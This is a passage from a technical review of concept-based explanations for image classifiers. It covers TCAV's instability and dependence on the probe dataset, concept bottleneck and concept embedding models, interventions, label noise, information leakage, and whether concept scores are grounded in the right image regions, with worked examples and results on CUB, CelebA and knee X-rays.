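Suppose a network that detects skin cancer stores the outline of a microscope lens in the first number of its embedding and signs of melanoma in the second, and its melanoma score depends only on the second. The gradient of the score is then $(0, 1)$. If many of the example pictures with a lens also show melanomas, the concept classifier may return $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, which mixes the two. The derivative along $v$ is 0.8 for every photograph, so the lens gets a TCAV score of 1 although it has no effect on the melanoma score. Repeating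 the test with new random pictures would not reveal the error, because the same example pictures produce it each time.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) created this situation deliberately in *ICON decomposition*. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs without microscope outlines, so the network could not have learned to rely on them. They then tested it on sets in which they had added the outline to some of the melanomas. As the correlation between outline and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, a linear probe still gave the outline up to 12% of the total importance it assigned to nine such artefacts and nine diagnoses. Two scores based on concept activation vectors also stayed high for the outline.

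Another test involved adding a timestamp that no training photograph had contained. The standard concept-vector score for the timestamp varied from 0.5% to 11% across test sets, although the network was the same.

Their own method, ICON, considers all the concepts and the diagnosis together. It divides the variation in a layer's embeddings and assigns any share that several concepts could explain to the strongest of them. ICON scored both unlearned artefacts below 1%. It can detect the microscope outline when a network relies on it, since ICON's score for the outline rose from about zero to 43% across ten networks trained to rely on it to different degrees.

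ICON is still an approximation. In simulated images where the researchers knew the true importance of each concept, its error in the last hidden layer was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative. Its rule for shared variation could also hide a concept the network uses if a correlated concept looks stronger. It can only separate concepts someone has labelled, though it reports how much variation the labelled concepts leave unexplained.

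### Another probe dataset, another explanation

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same classifier of 365 kinds of scene using each of two sets of labelled pictures, ADE20k and Pascal, which are both parts of the Broden dataset.

The method of *Network Dissection* gave 60 of 123 units very different labels depending on whether it used the ADE20k or Pascal dataset. One unit was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. The choice of dataset also changed the results when a weighted sum of labelled concepts was fitted to the network's predictions. For hockey arenas, the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

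For TCAV, they computed vectors for 32 concepts from each dataset and measured the cosine similarity between the two vectors for each concept, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was about 0.08, so the two vectors for a concept such as "box" were, on average, nearly perpendicular. Both sets of vectors still detected their concepts fairly well in their own datasets, which is possible because many different boundaries can separate a few hundred examples in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Accuracy on held-out pictures from the same dataset is therefore little evidence that a vector is the only direction for a concept.

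The datasets also differ in content. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but 0.5% of ADE20k's, and a vector for "dog" can pick up whatever else tends to appear with dogs. Ramaswamy and colleagues sensibly recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, but few datasets have concept labels, so researchers often can't find a suitable one.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

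If a network recognises a bathroom by first recognising a toilet, toilets should be easier to learn than bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers to detect concepts from the embeddings of a standard network. They compared the classifiers' performance on concepts with trained networks' performance on classes. They measured performance by average precision, which is high when the images that contain a concept rank at the top, and adjusted this measure so that rare and common concepts were comparable.

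The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. The gap was larger in CUB, with 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. One method explained the scene class "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, using the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. Toilet scored highest of the five at 39.9%, and the other four scored below 20%.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, and, based on a study with people, they recommend at most 32 concepts per explanation. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the class figures come from networks trained for those classes, whereas the concept figures come from linear classifiers on top of a network trained for something else. Errors in CUB's attribute labels must also lower the concept figures. A network might also use a toilet when one is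 clearly visible and rely on tiles otherwise. The gaps are large enough to cast doubt on whether networks generally work out the concepts first, but they don't rule out that a particular concept matters.

### How far the scores vary between runs

A researcher who repeats TCAV with new random pictures may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, showed mathematically that the variance of the vector falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures. Their experiments on images, text and tables matched this result, but in most settings the variance of the TCAV score hardly fell as $N$ increased.

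The sign is to blame. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, model the derivative for one photograph as a true value $\mu$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2/N$. The probability that it comes out positive is then

$$P(S > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the concept has no effect, $\mu = 0$ and the probability is one half however large $N$ is. If the effect is tiny, with $\mu/\sigma = 0.01$, the probability is 54% with 100 pictures and 84% with 10,000. Photographs with derivatives near zero thus keep changing sides long after the vector has settled.

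Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random pictures among several runs and averaging the scores. Schnoor and colleagues disagree and would use all the pictures to compute one accurate vector. They then replace each photograph's yes-or-no count with $\Phi(S/\tau)$, where $S$ is the photograph's estimated derivative and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of that estimate. Under their model, this is the probability that the true derivative is positive.

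If $\tau = 0.5$ for both photographs in the earlier example, the derivatives 0.4 and $-0.5$ become 0.79 and 0.16, and the score is 0.47 instead of 0.5. A version of the method with a gentler curve has the same average as the repeated runs and no larger variance, at least if the noise is normally distributed. The researchers also tried it on ten CUB attributes and ten species.

The new score handles uncertainty better but still does not measure the size of an effect. With enough pictures, $\tau$ becomes so small that a derivative of 0.001 counts almost as much as one of 40.

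Researchers must also choose what to compare the concept with, and more pictures do not help with that choice. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, point out that the vector can depend strongly on the examples without the concept, which researchers choose rather arbitrarily, and they show that an attacker can exploit this. Kim and colleagues use this dependence deliberately when they compute a vector for stripes against dots and meshes instead of random pictures. That vector provides a narrower test of whether the network's zebra score depends on stripes as opposed to other patterns. Its score can differ from the one for stripes against random photographs, even if both are perfectly stable.

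## Concept bottleneck models, which predict the class from concepts

Training a concept bottleneck model ties each concept to one number in the network. Given a photograph of a bird, the model computes a list of concept scores, such as 0.9 for "blue crown", and then predicts the species from that list alone. Researchers therefore don't have to search the network for each concept, as they do when they use concept activation vectors on a network that wasn't trained to represent those concepts.

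Koh and colleagues build a concept bottleneck model by taking an ordinary image classifier, resizing one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and training those units to match the concept labels. The part up to this layer is $g$, the rest is $f$, and the prediction is $f(g(x))$. In their bird model, $g$ is a large convolutional network with 112 outputs, and $f$ computes one weighted sum of those outputs per species. The model needs concept labels only during training. The idea was already old in 2020, but earlier versions had fallen behind networks that predict classes directly from pixels.

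### Three ways to train the two parts

Let $c_i$ be the concept labels of photograph $x_i$ and $y_i$ its class. $L_C$ is the total penalty for wrong concept scores and $L_Y$ the penalty for a wrong class. Independent training fits the two parts separately:

$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_i L_C\big(g(x_i), c_i\big), \qquad \hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c_i), y_i\big)$$

The class labels influence only $f$, which learns from the true concepts. But when the model classifies a new photograph, $f$ receives the concepts predicted by $\hat g$, including any mistakes.

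Sequential training fits $\hat g$ in the same way and then trains $f$ on its output:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x_i)), y_i\big)$$

Now $f$ can adapt to those mistakes, for example by giving less weight to a concept that $\hat g$ often gets wrong. The class labels still cannot change the concept scores.

Joint training fits everything at once:

$$\hat f, \hat g = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda\, L_C\big(g(x_i), c_i\big) \Big]$$

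In joint training, the class labels also influence the concept scores. Training will make the score for "crest" slightly less accurate if this lowers the species classification loss by more than it raises the weighted concept loss. The constant $\lambda$ sets this weight. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier, and as it grows, the result approaches sequential training.

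On CUB, the majority-vote concept labels give $g$ class information under all three schemes, so the separation is weaker than in the formulas.

### The original results on birds and knees

Koh and colleagues compared the three schemes with a standard network trained without concept labels. In the table, the knee error is the root mean squared error on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

| Training | Species accuracy, CUB | Concept accuracy, CUB | Error in knee grade |
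|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 80.1% | 96.9% | 0.418 |
| Standard | 82.5% | 90.7%, by linear probe | 0.441 |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck models did as well as the standard network or slightly better. On the birds they did worse, although joint training closed most of the gap. Accuracy overstates how well the linear probes on the standard network predict concepts, because most concepts are absent from most birds. On F1, which gives no credit for correct "absent" answers, the probes scored 0.77 and the bottleneck models 0.92.

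The sequential knee model needed only about a quarter of the X-rays to match the standard network. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simplified linear setting with $k$ concepts and $d$ input numbers. Let $E$ be a model's error beyond what noise makes unavoidable, and let $r$ be the amount of noise in the concepts divided by the amount in the target, both measured as variances. For independent training on a very large dataset, their result amounts to

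$$\frac{E_{\text{bottleneck}}}{E_{\text{standard}}} \le \frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}.$$

With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and $r = 0.1$, the bound is 0.1. If the concepts are as noisy as the target, the bound rises to about 0.5. Concept labels should therefore help most when they are cleaner than the class labels, but on CUB they are probably noisier.

Another experiment tested reliance on the background. The researchers cut out the CUB birds and pasted them onto new scenes. Each species was paired with one type of place during training, and the pairings were reshuffled at test time. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the bottleneck models 48% to 50%. Many species share a concept, so the bottleneck models had seen each concept against many backgrounds. But their error rate was only 20% to 24% on the original photographs, which shows that the concept scores still depended heavily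 on the scene.

### Correcting one concept

A person can inspect the concept scores, replace a wrong one and let $f$ recompute the class. This is an intervention. Consider an invented model with three concepts and two species:

$$\text{Blue Jay} = 2\,(\text{blue crown}) + 3\,(\text{crest}) + 2\,(\text{black collar}) - 2$$

$$\text{Indigo Bunting} = 3\,(\text{blue crown}) - 2\,(\text{crest}) - 1\,(\text{black collar})$$

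In a photograph of a Blue Jay with its crest lying flat, the model misses the crest. A birder corrects that one score.

| | Blue crown | Crest | Black collar | Blue Jay score | Indigo Bunting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| After | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

Each class score changes by the concept's weight times the correction. The Blue Jay score rises by $3 \times 0.9 = 2.7$, the Indigo Bunting score falls by $2 \times 0.9 = 1.8$, and the prediction changes to Blue Jay.

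Correcting a concept to its true value can also make the class prediction worse. Raising "blue crown" from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.2 to the Blue Jay score and 0.3 to the Indigo Bunting score, so Indigo Bunting, the wrong species, moves further ahead.

The intervention changes a concept's value in the model and does not simulate a change to the bird. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's swelling score can still improve its prediction of the arthritis grade.

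### How much corrections help, and which to make first

Koh and colleagues simulated the birder by copying the correct values from the dataset. For the knees, they corrected concepts in a fixed order, and correcting the first two lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For the birds, they corrected whole groups of concepts, since someone who names the wing colour answers every question about wing colour at once. They left out concepts not visible in the photograph. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups.

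The bird results are optimistic, as the researchers acknowledge, because the "correct" concept values are labels shared by the whole species. Each correction therefore also gives the model information about which species the bird is.

How much a model gained from correcting its concepts depended on how it was trained. On the knee X-rays, the independent model performed best once all ten concepts were correct, because its $f$ had learned from true concept values. A joint model whose $\lambda$ was too small got slightly worse when it received true values, so its units no longer represented the concepts they were labelled with.

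The sequential and joint bird models were also difficult to correct. Their $f$ uses raw scores with no fixed maximum, so there is no obvious value for "present". The researchers used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". A joint model with scores between 0 and 1 responded better to corrections, but its species error without them was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the joint model with raw scores.

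The bird experiment corrected groups in random order, which wastes many corrections. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) compares several ways of choosing which concepts to correct first. On CUB, halving the species error took 43 corrections in random order but only 12 when starting with the concepts whose scores were most uncertain. On a dataset of skin conditions, the best practical rule was to pick the concept with the largest expected effect on the class, though the advantage over random order was smaller.

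In the invented example, the uncertainty rule would select the collar first, because its score of 0.6 is closest to one half. Correcting it to 1 gives 2.1 for Blue Jay and 1.5 for Indigo Bunting, so the model now predicts Blue Jay. The rule works less well when a wrong score is close to 0 or 1, like the crest's score of 0.1. Correcting the largest errors first does very well in the same comparison, but it requires already knowing the true concept values.

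On the cartoon-robot benchmark by Skirzyński and colleagues, correcting at most one well-chosen concept per robot raised accuracy from 84.5% to 91.8%, given perfect answers and the full list of relevant concepts. Correcting all the uncertain concepts added only 0.2 points. When a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time made the corrections, accuracy was 88.6% with at most one correction per robot and 86.0% with no limit, because having no limit gave the expert more chances to overwrite a correct score with a wrong one.

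A seemingly harmless change to $f$ can also remove most of the benefit of correcting concepts. In the same study, a rule that knees could not count against one of the two robot types set the weight for knees to zero. This made the model more accurate without corrections, because it had detected knees no better than chance. But correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, instead of about 8.

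Most of this evidence still comes from simulated users. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, replaces groups of concepts with their dataset labels in random order. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) observed real users. Experts divided their edits almost evenly between fixing errors and changing concepts to see how the prediction would change. Lay participants mostly did the latter when the model was accurate, and made more edits when it was inaccurate. The paper presents this as support for the models' interpretability, but notes that repeated probing may be impractical. A curve of accuracy against the number of corrected concepts therefore measures only part of what people use interventions for.

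### When the list lacks a concept

If two photographs have the same concept scores, $f$ has to give them the same class. It therefore cannot separate two species that differ only in a concept the model does not score, unless that concept affects the other scores.

In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) used CelebA to build a task in which the labelled concepts don't fully determine the class. They combined eight yes-or-no attributes of a face into $2^8 = 256$ classes but gave the models labels for only six attributes. Knowing all six still leaves four possible classes. A plain bottleneck with concept scores between 0 and 1 reached 25.1% accuracy, and a network without concept labels reached 26.8%.

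One remedy is to add units without concept labels, which can pass other information to $f$. This raised accuracy to 30.2%, but correcting concepts then had little effect, presumably because $f$ could get much of its information about the class from the extra units. Koh and colleagues had warned that such a side channel makes it impossible to change one concept in isolation, because the channel may also carry information about that concept.

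### A vector for each concept

Concept embedding models try to keep both the accuracy and the corrections. For each concept $i$, the network computes two vectors from the photograph, $c_i^+$ for "present" and $c_i^-$ for "absent". From the pair it also computes a score $p_i$ between 0 and 1, which training compares with the concept label. The vector that goes to $f$ is a mixture:

$$\hat c_i = p_i\, c_i^+ + (1 - p_i)\, c_i^-$$

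Suppose "crest" has $c^+ = (2, 1)$, $c^- = (0, -1)$ and a score of 0.1. The mixture is $0.1 \times (2, 1) + 0.9 \times (0, -1) = (0.2, -0.8)$. If a birder corrects the score to 1, the mixture becomes $(2, 1)$. During training, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues make each such correction with a probability of 25%, so that $f$ learns to respond to corrections.

The concept embedding model scored 30.6% on the CelebA task. On CUB with all 112 concepts, it scored 77.1%, compared with 73.0% for the plain bottleneck and 73.4% for the network without concept labels. With a random quarter of the concepts, it scored 76.8%.

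Corrections helped much more than in the model with extra units, and on CelebA they also helped more than in plain bottlenecks. On CUB, where the concept list is nearly complete, plain bottlenecks trained jointly or independently tended to gain more from correct interventions but lost accuracy faster when the interventions were wrong.

### What the vectors cost

The class no longer depends only on numbers that a person can read. In the CUB model, the person sees 112 scores, but $f$ predicts the species from 112 vectors of 16 numbers each, or 1,792 numbers. Two photographs with identical scores can therefore receive different species. Even the vector for "crest present" varies between photographs, because the network computes it from the pixels, so a person who sets the score to 1 does not know what other information the vector carries.

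A small experiment in the same paper makes it possible to prove that the vectors carry more than their names. The label is positive if exactly one of two concepts is present, and $f$ is a weighted sum. If each vector depended only on its own concept, the class score would have the form $A(c_1) + B(c_2)$, and then

$$[A(0) + B(0)] + [A(1) + B(1)] = [A(0) + B(1)] + [A(1) + B(0)].$$

The left side would have to be negative and the right side positive, which is impossible. Plain bottlenecks scored about 51%, roughly what guessing would give, but the concept embedding model scored 99.2%, so at least one of its vectors must contain information about the other concept.

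The same thing seems to happen on CUB. A concept's vectors lie close together for birds of the same species. When the model was trained on 28 concepts, linear probes could predict the other 84 from its vectors with 94.3% accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues take this as a sign that the vectors are interpretable, but it equally suggests that the concept vectors encode the species. Saralajew and colleagues find that the readable scores alone cannot reproduce the model's class predictions, falling short by 7 points with shared labels and 15 with image-level labels.

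Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also propose a concept alignment score, which is high if images with similar vectors share the same concept label. On CUB their model scored 86.1%, but a network trained without concepts scored 82.1%, slightly above the plain bottlenecks. The researchers suggest that many concepts occur only in certain species, so a model can score highly just by grouping the birds by species. A high score on CUB is therefore weak evidence that a model is interpretable.

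The extra capacity does not reliably replace a missing concept either. In the robot benchmark with incomplete foot labels, a probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet recovered the foot shape from the vectors 99% of the time, so the vectors did contain it. But a probe trained on familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones, so a model trained on the familiar robots could not reliably use that information.

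### Training on corrupted labels

Unlike an ordinary classifier, a concept bottleneck model needs concept labels, and these can be wrong. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) tested how much such errors matter by flipping each label between "present" and "absent" with a fixed probability. They used CUB and Animals with Attributes 2, and trained the concept predictor and the class predictor independently. The table gives the results for CUB.

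| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy with every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

As noise in the concept labels increased, concept accuracy fell slowly but species accuracy fell sharply. With 112 concepts, an accuracy of 96.5% means about 4 wrong concepts per bird, and 85.4% means about 16. Even 10% noise lowered species accuracy by 16.6 points. On the animal dataset, accuracy dropped by only 9.4 points at 30% noise but more than halved at 40%. Corrupting the species labels as well lowered accuracy only slightly more.

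Correcting the concepts cannot fully repair a model trained on noisy labels. At 40% noise, a model with every concept corrected was still less accurate than an uncorrected model trained on clean labels. An intervention corrects the input to $f$ but not its weights, which were also learned from the corrupted labels. For one sparrow, the weight of "grey back", normally among the most useful concepts, fell to almost zero.

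The noise lowered accuracy much more for some concepts than for others. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy falls by more than the average, and about 23% of concepts were susceptible. At 40% noise, accuracy was 39.6% on these concepts and still 98.6% on the others. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the prediction were all susceptible.

The researchers suspect that ambiguous and rare concepts suffer most. Arithmetic supports this for rare concepts. If a concept is present in 10% of photographs and 40% of labels flip, the share labelled "present" becomes $0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 42\%$, and only one in seven of those labels is correct. An accuracy below 50% on a yes-or-no question also means that the network is wrong more often than right, perhaps because it answers "absent" for features that the species does have.

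The proposed remedy has two parts. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method, looks for weights $w$ at which the loss $\ell$ stays low even after the worst small change $\varepsilon$ to them:

$$\min_w \max_{\|\varepsilon\| \le \rho} \ell(w + \varepsilon)$$

After training, a person corrects the most uncertain concepts first. At 20% label noise, the training method alone raised species accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2%. Correcting the ten most uncertain concepts raised it to 82.0% with ordinary training and 85.1% with the new training method. Correcting ten random concepts with ordinary training gave 62.1%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the person's corrections. The training method helped by a similar amount on clean labels, so its benefit does not come mainly from countering noise. At 40% noise, the training method and corrections together reached only 12.4%.

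Random flips are also easier to remove than many real errors. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species, so if 20% of labels were flipped independently, a majority vote within each species would restore nearly all the original labels. The vote would not correct a mistake that most workers make, such as calling a rufous belly red. Park and colleagues tested a simple form of correlated noise, in which concept labels change only when the species label does, and found that uncertainty still identified the susceptible concepts.

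Park and colleagues found that concept embedding models and three other variants of the bottleneck model clearly lost both concept accuracy and species accuracy as label noise increased. They also tested whether sharpness-aware minimisation protects susceptible concepts in such variants. Concept embedding models gained at most 0.2 points from it, while one of the other variants gained 3.7 points at 40% noise.

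## Whether a concept score reflects what is visible in the image

When a concept bottleneck model outputs "striped wing, 0.9" for a photo of a bird, the network may not have detected stripes on the wing, and its species prediction may not depend on them. The network may compute the score from the wrong evidence, such as the bird's head, in which case the score lacks grounding. The prediction may also depend on class information that the named concepts don't express, which researchers call leakage. A model can have one fault without the other, and high accuracy on species and concepts doesn't rule out either.

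### Class information in the decimals

Suppose a model counts any "blue crown" score above 0.5 as "present". Indigo Buntings usually get 0.55 and Blue Jays 0.65. The part of the model that predicts the species can then learn this rule:

$$\text{Blue Jay score} - \text{Indigo Bunting score} = 10\,(\text{blue crown}) - 6$$

The difference is −0.5 for the bunting and +0.5 for the jay, so the model distinguishes the two species by a concept they share. A reader of the explanation sees "blue crown: present" for both birds. The gap between 0.55 and 0.65 might reflect a real difference in colour, but it could also come from the jay's crest or the background. If a birder correctly raises the bunting's score to 1, the difference becomes 4 and the model switches its prediction to Blue Jay.

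*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that concept scores can easily carry information about an image other than whether the concepts are present. The researchers trained a network to detect two concepts in handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using images that contained no fours or fives. Both concepts were absent from every image, so the correct labels gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network that received only the two concept scores classified digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

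The researchers had trained the concept scores before the odd-or-even task, so the task could not have influenced the scores. In their account, a score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else. A 9 presumably lies closer to that boundary than a 0 does, and the exact score preserves this difference.

Leakage gets worse when the concept list is incomplete. In another experiment, the class depended on three independent yes-or-no facts and was positive if at least two were true. Two of the facts do not determine the class when they differ, which happens half the time. The best possible AUC from two facts, the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one, is 0.875. A bottleneck model with only those two concepts, trained jointly on concepts and class, reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must have carried information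 about the third fact. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept did not solve the problem, because the unit did not reliably learn it.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal definition. Let $C_i$ be the true label of a concept, $\hat C_i$ the model's representation of it and $Y$ the class. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Class information leaks through the concept if

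$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).$$

In practice, researchers can only estimate the left side, so *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses artificial data with a controlled amount of information leakage.

One remedy is to round the scores, so that 0.55 and 0.65 both become 1. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding returned accuracy to about 50% on two artificial datasets whose concepts carried no class information. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about an image.

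In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) report that training the class predictor on concept probabilities improves its accuracy but harms the concept predictions and makes corrections less useful. They name an insufficient set of concepts as one cause.

### Recovering the species from the scores

To look for leakage in models trained on CUB, Saralajew and colleagues froze each model's concept scores and fitted a linear probe to predict the species from those scores alone. If the probe is much less accurate than the model, the model probably uses information that its scores don't show. The table gives species accuracy in per cent for a jointly trained standard bottleneck and a concept embedding model, which passes a vector for each concept to the class predictor.

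| Model | Concept labels | Model itself | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | shared by species | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | – |
| Concept embedding | shared by species | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| Standard | image-level | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | – |
| Concept embedding | image-level | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 |

A linear probe on the concept embedding model's vectors comes close to the model's own accuracy, so the vectors contain the information that the scores lack. The probes on the scores therefore did not fail merely because linear probes are too weak.

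The standard model's smaller gap is harder to interpret because its class predictor receives only the concept outputs and cannot bypass them. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap may arise because they fitted the probe separately, whereas the model's class predictor was trained with the rest of the network.

Rounding barely lowers the probe's accuracy for models trained on shared labels. If the rounded scores match a species' list of 112 concepts, they identify the species even without the decimals. Rounding removes much more information from the scores of models trained on image-level labels, particularly the concept embedding model.

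With shared labels, the species can be identified from even the standard model's scores 69% of the time, compared with 37.5% from the image-level annotations. The network's scores may be more accurate than the annotations for some concepts, or the network may compute them from cues to the species.

### Limiting each score to a small patch

To find out where the extra information comes from, Saralajew and colleagues trained networks whose concept scores depend on only a small part of the image. They used BagNets, convolutional networks in which each grid position depends on a square patch of fixed size. A 33×33-pixel patch covers about 2% of a 224×224-pixel image. Each concept score is the highest match at any position, so it comes from a single patch, which can be anywhere in the image.

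The researchers trained these networks on shared concept labels without the species labels, and then fitted a probe as before.

| Patch behind each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the class information in the ordinary network's scores comes from outside a local patch. But concept accuracy also fell, because a very small patch cannot contain a whole wing pattern or beak, and this could explain much of the loss in species accuracy. When Park and colleagues corrupted a fifth of the concept labels, concept accuracy fell by about five points and species accuracy fell by 24, even though the network could still use the whole image.

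The researchers also acknowledge that replacing the network may change more than the patch size, and that they did not test every combination of design choices. They present the results as evidence about how class information enters the scores, without claiming to measure each cause exactly.

They describe the 43% for the largest patches as close to what the annotations support. But this model was trained on shared labels, while the 37.5% comes from image-level labels. The same design reached only 25% when trained on image-level labels.

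A comparison with the patch size held constant gives clearer evidence of leakage. When Saralajew and colleagues added species labels to the training of the 33-pixel model, the probe's accuracy at identifying species from the concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

Class information can also affect concept scores through the length of the embedding vector. An ordinary concept score is a dot product, so a longer embedding can raise the scores of many concepts. In one standard model, the lengths of the embedding and the concept weights accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores. Giving all these vectors the same length reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, while concept accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%. The original species accuracy was low for CUB, so the effect may differ in size in more accurate models.

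### The head as a stand-in for the wing

A BagNet score can be traced to one patch without a heat map. Saralajew and colleagues used this to check whether concept scores came from the right body parts. For each concept that the 33-pixel model correctly marked as present, they measured the distance between the highest-scoring patch and the keypoint of the matching part. The table gives the share of cases in which the patch's centre was within about 34 pixels of the keypoint.

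| Body part | Trained on shared labels | Trained on image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image, so the results for tails and legs are roughly what random points would give, or worse. The model trained on shared labels mostly used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. This works with shared labels because a patch that identifies the species predicts its wing colour as well as its crown colour.

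Image-level labels reduced the reliance on the head but did not ensure that a concept's score came from the right body part. A stricter test used pairs of concepts with the same description but different body parts, and checked whether the highest-scoring patch was closer to the right part than to the other. It was closer in 56.9% of cases with image-level labels and 51.9% with shared labels, while chance would give 50%. All these tests cover only concepts the model correctly marked as present, so they don't show where its false detections come from.

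The researchers then blurred the body part each concept referred to and measured how far the score fell, compared with blurring a random area or an unrelated part. In the 33-pixel model trained on shared labels, whose scores range from −1 to 1, blurring the matching part lowered the score by 0.437 on average, 0.355 more than blurring a random area. Blurring had a much larger effect on head concepts (0.755) than on the others (0.135), which again suggests that the model relied on the head.

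In the concept embedding model, whose scores range from 0 to 1, blurring the part a concept describes lowered its score by only 0.034, which was 0.017 more than blurring a random area and 0.003 more than blurring an unrelated part. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. Someone comparing the concept scores before and after the blurring would usually have found little to explain the new prediction.

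The drops in the two models are not directly comparable because the models differ in their underlying network, the cropping of photographs, the scale of their scores and the cases tested. Saralajew and colleagues therefore compare only the kinds of blurring within each model. The 0-to-1 scale may also hide part of the response. If a raw score falls from 7 to 4, the probability usually calculated from it falls only from 0.999 to 0.982. The researchers did not test corrections by users, so the harm to such interventions is inferred from these results.

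### Other tests of concept location

Saralajew and colleagues summarise several earlier studies with similar findings. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) showed heat maps for concepts such as leg colour that highlighted the whole bird. This is weak evidence, because they showed only a few heat maps and heat maps can be unreliable. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this systematically by checking whether each concept's map peaked near the correct CUB keypoint. Most concepts in standard bottleneck models failed this test across eight underlying networks.

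Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) masked parts of the image, a test that does not depend on a heat map. For concept embedding models and a probabilistic variant, concept accuracy changed by at most 3.5 points, whether they masked the relevant region or an irrelevant one. A model that can still give the right leg colour when the legs are hidden is probably using some other cue.

Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested post-hoc concept bottleneck models. Such a model takes a trained network, finds a concept activation vector for each concept, measures how far an image's embedding points along each vector (the concept score), and predicts the class from a weighted sum of these scores. The researchers ranked concepts by their contribution to the prediction, which is the concept score times its weight.

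On CUB, the top-ranked concept was present in only 49% of test images according to the dataset's labels, and in 55% of those where the predicted species was correct. For example, the top concept for an American Redstart was "white throat", although the bird's throat was black.

These figures may exaggerate the problem. Concept scores in these models can be negative, and a negative score times a negative weight gives a positive contribution. "White throat" could therefore rank first because the absence of a white throat supports the prediction, but the measure would count this as an error. When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by their scores alone, the top concept was present in 84% of images. A list that includes "white throat" without marking it as absent would still mislead a reader.

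The location results avoid this ambiguity because the keypoint marks the throat whatever its colour. Aysel and colleagues checked whether the centre of the relevant body part fell within the twelfth of the image where the concept's map was most active. For top-ranked concepts it did 13.3% of the time, compared with about 8% for a random twelfth. When they used the most active half of the image, the figure rose to only 59%.

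### Birds with one attribute replaced

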